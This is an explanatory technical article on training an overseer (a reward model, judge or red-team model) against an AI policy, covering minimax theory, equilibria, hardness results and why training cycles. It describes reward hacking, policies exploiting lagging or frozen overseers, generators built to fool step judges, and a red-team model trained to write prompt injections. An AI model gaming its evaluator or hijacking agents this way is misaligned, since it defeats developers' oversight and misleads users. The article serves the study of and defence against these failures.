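# Keeping the overseer ahead when an overseer and a policy are trained against each other

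## What is an adversarially trained overseer, and what does it mean for it to be ahead?

An adversarially trained overseer is a machine-learning model that scores, monitors or judges the outputs of another model, the policy, and keeps learning while the policy learns to earn better scores from it. Their aims conflict at least in part, because the overseer learns to catch what the policy does wrong and the policy learns to leave it less to catch. Minimax optimisation is the mathematical study of such contests, in which one player lowers a quantity that the other raises. Its best-known application in machine learning is the generative adversarial network (GAN), a 2014 method for training models that produce images and other data. In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained language, video and music models against overseers in much the same way.

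### Why a fixed overseer is a problem

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine how likely it is to continue a text with each possible word fragment, or token. Reinforcement learning changes those weights by trial and error. The model, usually called the policy in this role, writes whole answers. A scoring rule gives each answer a number, the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely. A program can serve as the scoring rule for arithmetic, but it can't reliably judge whether an essay is helpful. The standard workaround is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes in three stages. Developers fine-tune the model on good demonstrations, then fit a second model, the reward model, to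 data on which answers people prefer, and finally train the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model is an overseer, and in this recipe its weights are frozen once the policy starts training against it. At best, it is accurate on the kinds of answers in its training data. But training pushes the policy toward any answer that scores high, including answers that the reward model overrates. Raising the score without doing the intended task better is called reward hacking. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case, in which an agent learned the video game Pong from a reward model fitted only to feedback from the beginning of training. The reward model captured only part of the goal, and in some runs the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys.

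In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute a similar failure in a video generator to "distributional escape", in which the generator moves away from the data the reward model was trained on and into a region where high scores no longer indicate good video. They argue that penalties for moving far from the starting policy delay this but do not prevent it. If so, starting with a more accurate reward model would not be enough, because training would still move the policy away from that model's data. The natural remedy is to keep training the overseer on whatever the policy currently produces. This has weaknesses too, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats gaming an evaluator that adapts alongside the policy as a separate category of reward hacking. Proposals in the alignment literature for "oversight leagues" and robust graders also address whether an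 overseer can stay ahead of a policy that learns from it.

### Three ways to set up the contest

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy, the model that the developers want to use, against a judge, which is the overseer. Both are language models. The developers have a set of prompts, each with a good reference answer, but no marking scheme. The policy reasons about a prompt and writes an answer. The judge sees the prompt and the answer, but not the reasoning, and outputs a probability that the answer came from the reference set. The judge is trained to tell reference answers from the policy's answers, and the policy is trained to raise the judge's probability, which is its only reward. The judge would probably rely on length, formatting or word choice at first. The hope is that once the policy matches those features, they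 stop being informative and the judge has to find deeper ones. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes a related design for music, in which a judge of realism supplements the policy's reward.

**A generator of deceptive outputs makes a judge harder to fool.** In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) wanted to improve a judge that marks each step of a mathematical solution as correct or incorrect. They trained a generator to rewrite correct steps into wrong ones that the judge would accept. The generator gets +1 if the new step is wrong and the judge accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the judge rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The judge gets +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. An algorithm decides whether the step is wrong by comparing its numbers,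 nouns and order of operations with a reference solution. The generator and judge take turns training, five updates each. After training, the judge guides a separate model, the solver, through new problems.

An overseer can also be trained against a policy that nobody intends to deploy. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained a policy to write poor responses that still earn high rewards from a reward model that scores whole responses, then added those responses to the reward model's training data. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already proposed training agents to find weaknesses in a reward model, with a person reviewing each failure. It also warned that developers might not be able to afford the extra data.

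OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a red-team model that learned to write prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page, email or file to hijack an AI agent that reads it. OpenAI trained GPT‑Red simultaneously with a varied set of defender models. GPT‑Red earned reward for causing a valid failure, such as a successful injection, and the defenders earned reward for resisting the attack and completing their original tasks. Each training scenario specified what GPT‑Red could control and what counted as success. OpenAI then used the finished GPT‑Red to generate attacks to train a production model, GPT‑5.6.

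Here the attacker is the overseer, since it looks for faults in the model that people will use. In the contest that Juneja and colleagues set up, the overseer is a judge and the attacker is its opponent, so a falling rate of successful attacks is a good sign for the judge. When the attacker is the overseer, the same fall may mean that the defender has few faults left, or that the attacker has stopped finding the ones that remain.

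### The contest as a formula

All three contests have roughly the same mathematical form. Let x stand for the weights of one player, y for the weights of the other, and f(x, y) for a single number that measures how the contest is going. One player wants f low and the other wants it high:

min over x of max over y of f(x, y)

| Contest | x, the player that lowers f | y, the overseer, which raises f | What f measures |
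|---|---|---|---|
| A judge scores the policy | the policy | the judge | how well the judge separates reference answers from the policy's answers |
| A generator hardens a judge | the generator | the judge | how often the judge's verdicts are right |
| A red-team model attacks a defender | the defender | the red-team model | how often attacks succeed |

The formula reads from left to right as an order of play: x moves, then y replies with full knowledge of x. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, stress that this order matters for neural networks. In simple, suitably curved problems "min max" and "max min" give the same value, but in general they do not, and the player who moves second has the advantage. The overseer's strongest reply to a given x is its best response. The value that f then takes defines the outer objective,

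Phi(x) = max over y of f(x, y),

which is the policy's loss when it faces an overseer at its best. Developers would like the policy to lower Phi. What the policy can actually lower at any moment is f against the overseer as it now stands. The distance between the present overseer and its best response is the lag.

The GAN makes the difference concrete. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator to produce samples and a discriminator D to estimate the probability that a sample is real, and they compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. Their f is the average of log D over real samples plus the average of log(1 − D) over generated ones. For a fixed generator they derived the best possible discriminator. If p(s) is the probability of a sample s under the real data and q(s) its probability under the generator, the best response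 is

D(s) = p(s) / (p(s) + q(s)).

Substituting this into f gives the outer objective Phi, which equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions. This divergence measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. Lowering Phi therefore moves the generator closer to the real data, whereas a generator that lowers f against an out-of-date discriminator may only be exploiting that discriminator's mistakes.

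Training moves both players by gradients. The gradient of f with respect to x is the direction in which a small change of x raises f fastest, and the step size, or learning rate, sets how far a player moves along it. In gradient descent-ascent (GDA), the basic rule for minimax problems, the policy steps down its gradient and the overseer steps up its own:

new x = x − a · (gradient of f with respect to x)

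new y = y + b · (gradient of f with respect to y)

The timescale ratio b/a expresses how fast the overseer moves relative to the policy. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, remark that where the order of play matters, practitioners often prefer the maximising player to converge faster. Giving the overseer extra steps serves a similar purpose. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that training the discriminator to completion after every change in the generator would take too much computation, so they proposed k discriminator steps for each generator step, which keeps the discriminator near its optimum if the generator changes slowly enough. They used k = 1 in their experiments, while Su and colleagues give their reward model ten steps.

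A toy example shows what happens when the overseer lags. Let x be how much the policy exhibits some bad behaviour, let y be how heavily the overseer penalises it, and let f(x, y) = 2xy − y². The overseer's best response is y = x, so Phi(x) = x², and the policy should reduce x to zero. The gradient the policy receives is 2y. At x = 1, the best response is y = 1, which gives a gradient of 2, equal to the slope of Phi. If y is only 0.5, the gradient is half that. If y = 0, the gradient is zero, and the score gives the policy no incentive to reduce x, even though the behaviour is as bad as before.

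The same case shows the difference between two versions of GDA. Suppose x starts at 1 and y at 0.5, with both step sizes at 0.1. The policy moves to x = 0.9. The overseer then moves to y = 0.6 under simultaneous updates, which use the old x, or to 0.58 under alternating updates, which use the new one. Over many steps, the two rules can behave quite differently. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, observe that alternation is more natural in practice, since a discriminator ought to react to the generator's latest update, but that most of the theory on improved versions of GDA assumes simultaneous updates because they are easier to analyse. Alternation has also long been preferred in practice for solving games, according to Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in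 Bilinear Games*.

Language models fit the formula less neatly than image generators do. A GAN's discriminator passes its gradient through the generated image into the generator's weights. Gradients can't pass through discrete text tokens, so reinforcement learning has to estimate the gradient from samples. Bou and colleagues use GRPO, in which the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a judge gives four answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the adjusted scores are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Training then makes the two better answers more likely and the two worse ones less likely. Because only differences within the group count, a judge that gives all four answers the same score gives the policy no training signal, whether that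 score is high or low.

One player's gain is not always the other's loss. In the scheme of Juneja and colleagues, both players lose a point if the generator leaves a step correct and the judge marks it as wrong, so they call their game general-sum rather than minimax. OpenAI rewards its defenders for finishing their tasks as well as for resisting attacks. Theorems about minimax problems apply to such systems only approximately.

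### Three meanings of "ahead"

An overseer can be called ahead of the policy when its lag is small, meaning that it is close to its best response to the current policy. This is the sense that matters for the direction of training. Lin and colleagues note that when y (here, the overseer) is not close enough to its best response, the gradient that x (the policy) receives is a poor guide to lowering Phi. But the best response is limited by what the overseer can represent. A judge too small to multiply can be at its best response and still accept wrong products, and Bou and colleagues found that more capable judges supplied better rewards.

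Being ahead can also mean that the overseer detects kinds of bad behaviour it never met in training. A small lag does not guarantee this, because an overseer perfectly fitted to the policy's current tricks may have forgotten earlier ones. Juneja and colleagues therefore train their judge on errors from both past and present versions of the generator. Testing for this ability requires material not used in training. OpenAI tested GPT‑Red on scenarios and goals that differed from those in its training. Juneja and colleagues evaluated their judge on problem sets outside its training distribution, where they report a gain of 5.3 percentage points over existing methods, compared with 3.4 on average. These figures measure the accuracy of a solver guided by the judge, so they are indirect evidence of how many unfamiliar errors the judge catches.

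In the most demanding sense, an overseer is ahead when its scores agree with the truth, so that outputs that really are good score high and the rest score low. An overseer with no lag can still fail to meet this standard. Su and colleagues point out that a judge trained only to separate real videos from generated ones learns to recognise realness, and can succeed by detecting artefacts that no viewer would notice or care about. They therefore add real videos labelled low-quality and train the judge to rank good real videos above bad ones. Bou and colleagues tested for agreement directly on tasks such as four-digit multiplication. They withheld the correctness check from training and used it afterwards to see whether the judge's scores followed the true error.

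The formula for the best discriminator suggests why multiplication is a favourable case. Each problem has one right answer, so a wrong answer has probability zero under the reference data, and the best discriminator scores it zero. Distinguishing reference answers from the policy's errors is therefore the same as distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Grant abstracts, another of the tasks, have no single right version, so the best discriminator measures resemblance to the abstracts in the reference set, whatever their merits.

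Optimisation theory directly addresses only lag. Its theorems take f as given and describe whether x and y converge, how fast, and how closely y follows its best response along the way. In practice, f is an average over a particular set of prompts, reference answers and labels. How well the overseer generalises to behaviour outside that set depends on the variety of the data and the overseer's capacity. Whether its verdicts are true depends on what the labels and reference answers reward, and if they reward the wrong thing, an overseer with less lag will enforce it more exactly.

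## What would the game settle on, and can training be sure to get there?

If the generator and discriminator of a GAN could be any functions at all, their game would have a single resting point. Goodfellow and colleagues found it in two steps, starting with the discriminator. For one sample s, f contains the terms

p(s) · log D(s) + q(s) · log(1 − D(s)),

where p(s) and q(s) are again the probabilities of s under the real data and under the generator. An unrestricted discriminator can choose D(s) separately for every s, so it only has to make each of these sums as large as possible. The slope of the sum with respect to D(s) is p(s)/D(s) − q(s)/(1 − D(s)). Setting the slope to zero gives D(s) = p(s)/(p(s) + q(s)). A sample that is three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output therefore gets a score of 0.75.

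The generator then has to minimise Phi, which is lowest when q = p because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is then zero. The best discriminator now outputs 1/2 for every sample, so f equals log 1/2 + log 1/2, or about −1.39. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, because no discriminator beats the constant 1/2 when q = p, and f is the same for every generator when the discriminator is constant. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) shows why the discriminator has to be constant. Against any fixed discriminator, the best generator produces only the samples that score highest, so it can exploit any unevenness in the scores.

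### What accuracy means at the end of the game

A perfectly trained overseer of this kind ends up guessing. Suppose the reference answers to a prompt take form A half the time and form B half the time, while the policy writes A 80% of the time. The best judge attributes A to the policy and B to the reference set. It correctly identifies 80% of the policy's answers and 50% of the reference answers, or 65% overall if it sees equal numbers of each. If the policy shifts to 60% A, even the best judge's accuracy falls to 55%. A judge that has learned nothing scores 50%, so accuracy alone can't show whether the overseer is ahead. A better check would be to freeze the policy, train a fresh judge against it for a long time, and see how much more accurate that judge becomes than the current overseer.

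Training ends differently when the judge learns from labels of right and wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the discriminator's objective amounts to estimating the probability of a label given the sample. In a GAN, the label is the sample's source, and the generator makes it harder to guess by imitating the data. If the label is instead whether a step of arithmetic is correct, imitation doesn't help the generator, because a wrong step stays wrong however well it is written. The best judge rejects wrong steps at every stage of training, and its accuracy can stay near 100%.

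The payoffs Juneja and colleagues chose allow an equilibrium like this. Against a judge that never errs, their generator gets 0 for a wrong step and −1 for a correct one, so it keeps writing wrong steps and the judge keeps catching them. High accuracy can still be misleading, because a judge that approves everything is almost always right once the policy makes almost no mistakes.

The GAN result also depends on idealised players. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training converges if both models have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its best response after every generator update, and the updates act on the distribution q itself. Phi is convex (bowl-shaped) in q, so small steps lead to the bottom. Real training instead updates a neural network's weights, and Phi can have many flat points as a function of those weights. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial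 Intelligence* (2026) notes that finite models and finite samples both invalidate the ideal analysis. For instance, a discriminator too small to represent p/(p + q) may output 1/2 while p and q still differ.

### Nash equilibria and local minimax points

Without the idealisation, it matters what counts as a resting point. A pair (x\*, y\*) is a Nash equilibrium if, for every x and y,

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*).

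The left inequality means the overseer cannot do better against x\*, and the right one means the policy cannot do better against y\*. A local Nash equilibrium only has to satisfy these inequalities for small changes to x\* or y\*. The right inequality keeps the overseer fixed at y\* while the policy changes. Jin and colleagues argue that this suits games in which both players move at once, but not GANs or adversarial training, where one player responds to the other.

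They propose the local minimax point instead. Here y\* must be a local best reply to x\*, and x\* must be a local minimum of the function

max over y within ε of y\* of f(x, y)

for every sufficiently small ε. The policy's alternatives now count only after the overseer has made a small adjustment in reply.

In one of their examples, f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y², the origin is a local minimax point but not a Nash equilibrium. At x = 0, the overseer has no reason to move, because f(0, y) = −y² is highest at y = 0. But if y stays at 0, the policy can lower f by moving x in either direction (at x = 0.1, f is −0.01), so the origin is not a Nash equilibrium. If the overseer replies to x = 0.1 with its best response, y = 0.25, f rises to 0.0525, and the policy is worse off than it was at the origin. In general, the best response is y = 2.5x, which gives Phi(x) = 5.25x². This is lowest at x = 0, so the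 origin is a local minimax point.

The curvature tests that Jin and colleagues derive lead to the same conclusion. Here f_xx and f_yy are the curvatures of f in each player's own direction, and f_xy is the interaction between them. A point where both gradients vanish and f_yy is negative is a local Nash equilibrium if f_xx is positive, and cannot be one if f_xx is negative. In this example f_xx is −2, so the point is not a local Nash equilibrium. It is still a local minimax point, because f_xx − f_xy²/f_yy is positive (−2 + 25/2 = 10.5). The interaction term represents the overseer's reply, and in this example only that reply keeps the policy in place. Whether gradient training is drawn to such a point depends on the two players' step sizes.

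Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, but a game may have neither. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give the example f(x, y) = (x − y)², with x and y both between 0 and 1. The policy lowers f by moving x towards y, and the overseer raises it by moving y away from x, so no pair of positions suits both. If the policy had to move first and the overseer could reply with any y, the policy would choose x = 0.5, which has the smallest worst case. But if the overseer is at y = 0, small steps take the policy from 0.5 towards 0, because its gradient doesn't reflect the overseer's option of jumping to y = 1. Jin and colleagues prove that a sequential game on a closed and bounded domain always has a globally best answer, but that the gradients need not vanish there.

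### GANs with no Nash equilibrium

These are toy functions, but GANs can also lack a Nash equilibrium, as Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) show in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*. In the one-dimensional version of their main example, the real data follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation above 1. The generator starts from noise with a standard deviation of 1 and can shift or narrow it but not widen it, so its output is always narrower than the data. They prove that the original GAN game has no Nash equilibrium in this setting, and neither do two variants based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

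The reason is visible when the generator is at its best position, a curve of width 1 centred on 0. Real samples outnumber generated ones in the tails, so the discriminator scores the tails highest. If the discriminator then stays fixed, the generator gains by shifting its whole curve into a tail, even though this makes its output less like the data.

A Nash equilibrium can exist even when the generator can't match the data. In the reverse case, where the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce, Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that the Wasserstein variants have one. High scores then lie at the centre and keep the generator there. An equilibrium also exists whenever the generator can match the training data exactly, but they consider it of little interest because such a generator merely overfits its training samples.

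They also trained three standard types of GAN on two image collections, handwritten digits and celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator updates each. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 updates. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator could not have gained from this extra training. But in all six runs the objective it was minimizing fell rapidly from the start, and the pictures lost their quality completely. This is what one would expect near a local minimax point once the overseer stops responding, though it doesn't establish that the trained pairs were at such points. The result also suggests that developers who train a judge alongside a policy, then freeze the judge and keep training the policy against it, may undo what the joint training achieved.

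Farnia and Ozdaglar suggest a compromise between the two kinds of resting point, the proximal equilibrium. It is a Nash equilibrium of a modified game, in which the overseer may adjust its position before f is evaluated but pays a penalty for the distance:

max over y′ of f(x, y′) − λ · (distance from y′ to y)².

*On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains that a very large λ recovers the ordinary Nash equilibrium, because it effectively keeps the overseer from moving, while a λ near zero lets the overseer reply freely. In the example −x² + 5xy − y², the origin passes the test for any λ up to 5.25. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that the best generator of a Wasserstein GAN gives a proximal equilibrium, and they propose training directly on the modified objective.

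### How hard a resting point is to find

Even when a resting point exists, an algorithm has to find it. Most research on this question concerns a modest target, the approximate stationary point, which is a pair (x, y) at which neither player can improve f at a rate above some small ε by moving in a permitted direction. For one player minimising a smooth loss, finding such a point is easy. Gradient descent needs at most about 1/ε² gradient evaluations, because every step lowers the loss and the loss can't fall forever. For two players, Daskalakis and colleagues proved that an approximate solution always exists but that finding one is PPAD-complete. Deciding whether a game has even an approximate global Nash equilibrium is harder still, and they proved that this problem is NP-hard.

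PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. In its standard example, a network of one-way paths has far too many nodes to list, but a small program gives the next and previous node for any node. Given one node that begins a path, the task is to find another end. One must exist, since a path in a finite network has to stop, but following the path could take exponentially many steps. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as this one, and a PPAD-complete problem is exactly as hard.

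CLS is a smaller class in which each node also carries a number that measures progress by rising along every path. Gradient descent on one loss has such a measure of progress, the loss itself. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that descent-ascent in general does not, and connects this with its tendency to cycle. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for all of PPAD or all of CLS, and nobody has proved that none exists.

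The 2020 proof did not cover the kind of constraints that apply to oversight. It used joint constraints, under which one player's permitted moves depend on where the other player is, and these forced x and y to stay close together. A policy and an overseer have separate weights, and developers can set either without regard to the other, so their constraints are what are called product constraints. The joint constraints could well have caused the difficulty, since *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) found PPAD-hardness even for functions that are linear in each player's variables when the two players have different constraints.

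Bernasconi and Castiglioni closed the gap in February 2026. They built functions whose variables behave like the gates of a logic circuit. A large distance between x and y stands for 1, and a small distance stands for 0. At any stationary point, either all the gates work, which solves one PPAD-hard problem, or some gate fails in a way that yields a solution to another.

Three further results followed within the year. In May, *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) extended the hardness result to algorithms that learn about f only by sampling it. In June, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) showed that the problem is hard even when f is a quadratic polynomial. In October, *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis,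 Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) showed that it is hard even with only two variables, one for each player.

| Result | Setting | What it rules out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues, 2020 | joint constraints | time polynomial in 1/ε and the number of variables d | PPAD ≠ P |
| the same work | joint constraints, f seen only through queries | fewer than exponentially many queries | nothing |
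| Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026 | product constraints | time polynomial in 1/ε and d | PPAD ≠ P |
| Bernasconi and colleagues, May 2026 | product constraints, f seen only through queries | fewer than exponentially many queries | nothing |
| Bernasconi and colleagues, June 2026 | product constraints, quadratic f | time polynomial in 1/ε and d | PPAD ≠ P |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, October 2026 | product constraints, one variable per player | time polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy | CLS is not contained in P |
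| the same work | as above, f seen only through queries | deterministic algorithms with fewer than about 1/√ε queries | nothing |

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The conditional results apply to algorithms that can read the whole program that computes f, and they would no longer show that the problem is hard if someone found a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD or CLS. The query bounds don't depend on whether such an algorithm exists. They count how many times an algorithm must query the value or gradient of f at a point, even if it can do unlimited computation between queries. Gradient training works by such queries, so the May result applies to it directly, but would not apply to a method that exploited the internal structure of f.

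None of these bounds depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026 with algorithms that are only slightly faster than exponential, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would make PPAD equal to P, but these algorithms are far from polynomial. Some other bounds on approximate Nash equilibria, including those in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026), assume "PPAD-ETH", a separate hypothesis that the path problem takes nearly exponential time. The results in the table don't depend on that hypothesis either.

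The results also differ in the accuracy they require. With only two variables, a computer can check a fine grid of points, so the October result matters only for methods that need many digits of precision. Its query bound is also mild, since 1/√ε is only 1,000 when ε = 0.000001. The results for many variables are more serious because they already hold when 1/ε grows polynomially with d. According to *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026), which independently reached the hardness result for quadratic functions, it is still unknown whether a coarser, constant accuracy is easy to achieve.

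### Why a particular training run may still succeed

Bernasconi and Castiglioni claim more than their theorem shows when they present it as a more fundamental reason why GANs have been hard to train. A hardness result means that no efficient algorithm succeeds on every function in a class. The proof uses functions designed to defeat algorithms, with a circuit encoded in them, and it does not imply that the contest between a language model and its judge resembles such a function. Finding the global minimum of a nonconvex loss is also intractable in the worst case, yet developers routinely train large networks successfully.

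The June result weakens this reply a little because its hard functions look simple. They are quadratic, and each variable appears in at most three terms. But their coefficients still encode a circuit. Developers also don't need a certified stationary point, since they can stop whenever the policy is good enough on tests they trust. The theorems do rule out a general guarantee, such as a training rule that efficiently reaches a resting point whatever the two models are.

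Guarantees remain possible for games with more structure. If f is concave in y, every local maximum of the overseer's learning problem is also a global one, and known algorithms find suitable local solutions in polynomial time. Neural-network overseers don't generally have this property. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, September 2026) shows that weaker conditions can be enough to reach a game-stationary point, where both players' gradients are zero. The method measures how much the overseer would gain by moving to the best reply near its current position, with a penalty for distance. This gain is zero exactly when the overseer's gradient is zero. The method then adds a large multiple of the gain to f and runs ordinary gradient descent on the sum, over both players' variables. It needs roughly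 1/ε² gradient evaluations, about the same as minimising a single loss.

One of their conditions keeps the search within a bounded region. The other holds if f curves in every direction of y wherever the overseer's gradient is zero. Large neural networks may well violate it, because their weights can usually change in many directions with almost no effect.

Reaching a game-stationary point also guarantees little for the overseer. There, y can be at a local maximum, a saddle point or even a local minimum, since the gradient is zero at all three. In one example from Dong and colleagues, f is 0 at the stationary point, but a best-responding overseer would raise it to 12.5. Neither the policy nor the overseer gets a signal to change there, even though the overseer could do much better.

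Jin and colleagues offer a guarantee closer to what developers want. They assume that, for any policy, some procedure can find an overseer reply that brings f within ε of its maximum. If the policy takes gradient steps against these replies, it approaches a stationary point of a smoothed version of Phi. Over T steps, the bound on the squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, down to a floor proportional to ε. The overseer's lag, measured here in the value of f, therefore limits how close to a stationary point the policy is guaranteed to get. When the overseer is a neural network, finding the near-best replies that the theorem requires is itself a nonconcave problem with no general guarantee.

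## Why do the two models chase each other in circles?

Gradient training can miss a resting point even when there is only one and anybody could find it by hand. The standard example is

f(x, y) = xy.

Let x measure how far the policy leans towards one of two tricks, trick A if x is positive and trick B if x is negative. Let y be the overseer's bias. A positive y penalises A and favours B, and a negative y does the reverse. If x or y is zero, f is zero, so neither player can change f by moving alone from the origin. The origin is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

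### The circle step by step

Suppose first that both players follow GDA continuously and at the same speed, so x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x. The squared distance from the origin, x² + y², then changes at the rate 2x·(−y) + 2y·x = 0, so the players stay the same distance from the equilibrium. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, they follow x = cos t and y = sin t, and complete a circle about every 6.3 units of time.

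| Time | Policy x | Overseer y | State of the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | the policy uses trick A, and the overseer has no bias |
| 1.6 | 0 | 1 | the policy has dropped A just as the penalty on A peaks |
| 3.1 | −1 | 0 | the policy uses trick B, and the overseer has forgotten A |
| 4.7 | 0 | −1 | the policy has dropped B just as the penalty on B peaks |

The overseer's bias trails the policy's behaviour by a quarter of a cycle. The value of f rises and falls twice per cycle, so a developer watching it would see each player gain about half the time, but neither would make lasting progress.

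The forgetting happens because the overseer has only one weight, y, so it can only start penalising B by undoing its penalty on A. With a separate weight for each trick, it could keep both penalties after the policy stopped using the tricks. Real overseers fall between these two cases. They have billions of weights, but many skills share them, and a penalty on A may also reduce accuracy on honest answers that resemble A.

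Actual training moves in steps of some finite size s. Under simultaneous updates, the new values are x − sy and y + sx, and the new squared distance is

(x − sy)² + (y + sx)² = (1 + s²)(x² + y²).

Every step therefore takes the pair further from the equilibrium. With s = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, so after 100 steps, or about one and a half turns, the distance is 1.64 times what it was at the start. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains that the continuous path is a circle, but a finite step follows the tangent and so lands outside it. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it. With s = 0.01, the distance still grows by 5% over 1,000 steps, which add up to the same amount of movement.

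Alternating updates, in which the overseer responds to the policy's new x, behave better. Now the quantity

x² + y² − s·xy

stays exactly the same from step to step. For any s below 2, this confines the pair to an ellipse. With s = 0.1 and a start at distance 1, the distance stays between 0.97 and 1.03 however long training lasts. Bailey and colleagues prove the equivalent for games with many variables, and they also prove that the pair can't converge, since it stays a minimum distance away from the equilibrium. Alternation thus stops the outward spiral but not the cycling. Optimistic updates, which extrapolate from the last two gradients, do spiral inwards on this example.

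The example has no curvature in either player's own direction. Seung (2019), in *Convergence of gradient descent-ascent analyzed as a Newtonian dynamical system with dissipation*, observes that (x² − y²)/2 is the same surface as xy turned by 45 degrees, but training on it goes straight to the origin. Seung compares the interaction between the players to a magnetic force, which bends a particle's path without slowing it, and suitable curvature to friction. If f curves less in the overseer's directions than in the policy's, everywhere and by a clear margin, and the resting points are isolated, then training that stays within bounds must settle at one of them.

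Of the earlier examples, 2xy − y² meets this condition, since the overseer's curvature is −2 and the policy's is 0, so training settles. In −x² + 5xy − y², both curvatures are −2 and the condition fails. When the two players learn at the same speed, they circle that game's local minimax point forever.

### The smallest GAN that circles

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same motion in a GAN with only two weights, which they call the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at the number 0. The generator always outputs a single number x. The discriminator gives any sample a score of y times the sample, and a higher score marks the sample as more likely to be generated. The objective is

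f(x, y) = g(xy) + g(0), with g(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)),

which is the original GAN objective in this setting.

Suppose the real data is at 0 and the generator's output lies to the right of it. The discriminator tilts its scores upward on the right, which pushes the output to the left. When the output reaches 0, it is identical to the real data, but the tilt is now at its steepest. The discriminator's gradient is zero at that point, so nothing flattens the tilt and the output overshoots. The tilt starts to flatten only once the output is on the left, and the process then repeats in the other direction.

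Eigenvalues give a precise account of this. Near a resting point, small deviations change over time like e^(λt), where the possible values of λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix that relates the players' velocities to their positions. A negative real part makes a deviation shrink, a positive one makes it grow, and an imaginary part makes it rotate. For the Dirac-GAN,

λ = ± g′(0) · i.

The slope g′(0) is 1/2, so the eigenvalues are ±0.5i, which produce rotation but no shrinking. *The Numerics of GANs* (2017), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, identifies eigenvalues with zero real parts and eigenvalues with large imaginary parts as the two causes of poor convergence in GANs.

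Training the discriminator more doesn't stop the circling in this case. Mescheder and colleagues show that, with alternating updates, taking more discriminator steps per generator step changes the speed of rotation but never damps it, and can even make training diverge if the steps are large. A higher learning rate for the discriminator didn't help in their experiments either. One likely reason is that the discriminator has no best response to approach, since a steeper tilt always raises f unless x is exactly 0.

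A gradient penalty does help. It charges the discriminator for how steeply its score changes as the sample changes. In the Dirac-GAN that steepness is y, so the penalty subtracts (γ/2)y² from the discriminator's objective, where γ sets its strength. The eigenvalues become

λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − g′(0)²).

Both real parts are negative for every γ above zero, so training that starts near the equilibrium converges if the steps are small enough. Some values for g′(0) = 1/2 show the effect of the strength.

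| Penalty γ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour near the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | circles forever |
| 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.49i | spirals in slowly |
| 1 | −0.5, twice | converges without rotation |
| 4 | −0.06 and −3.94 | no rotation, but one direction is very slow |

The toy example 2xy − y² has the same form, with γ = 2 and a coupling of 2 in place of g′(0). Its eigenvalues are −1 ± 1.73i, so its training path spirals inward.

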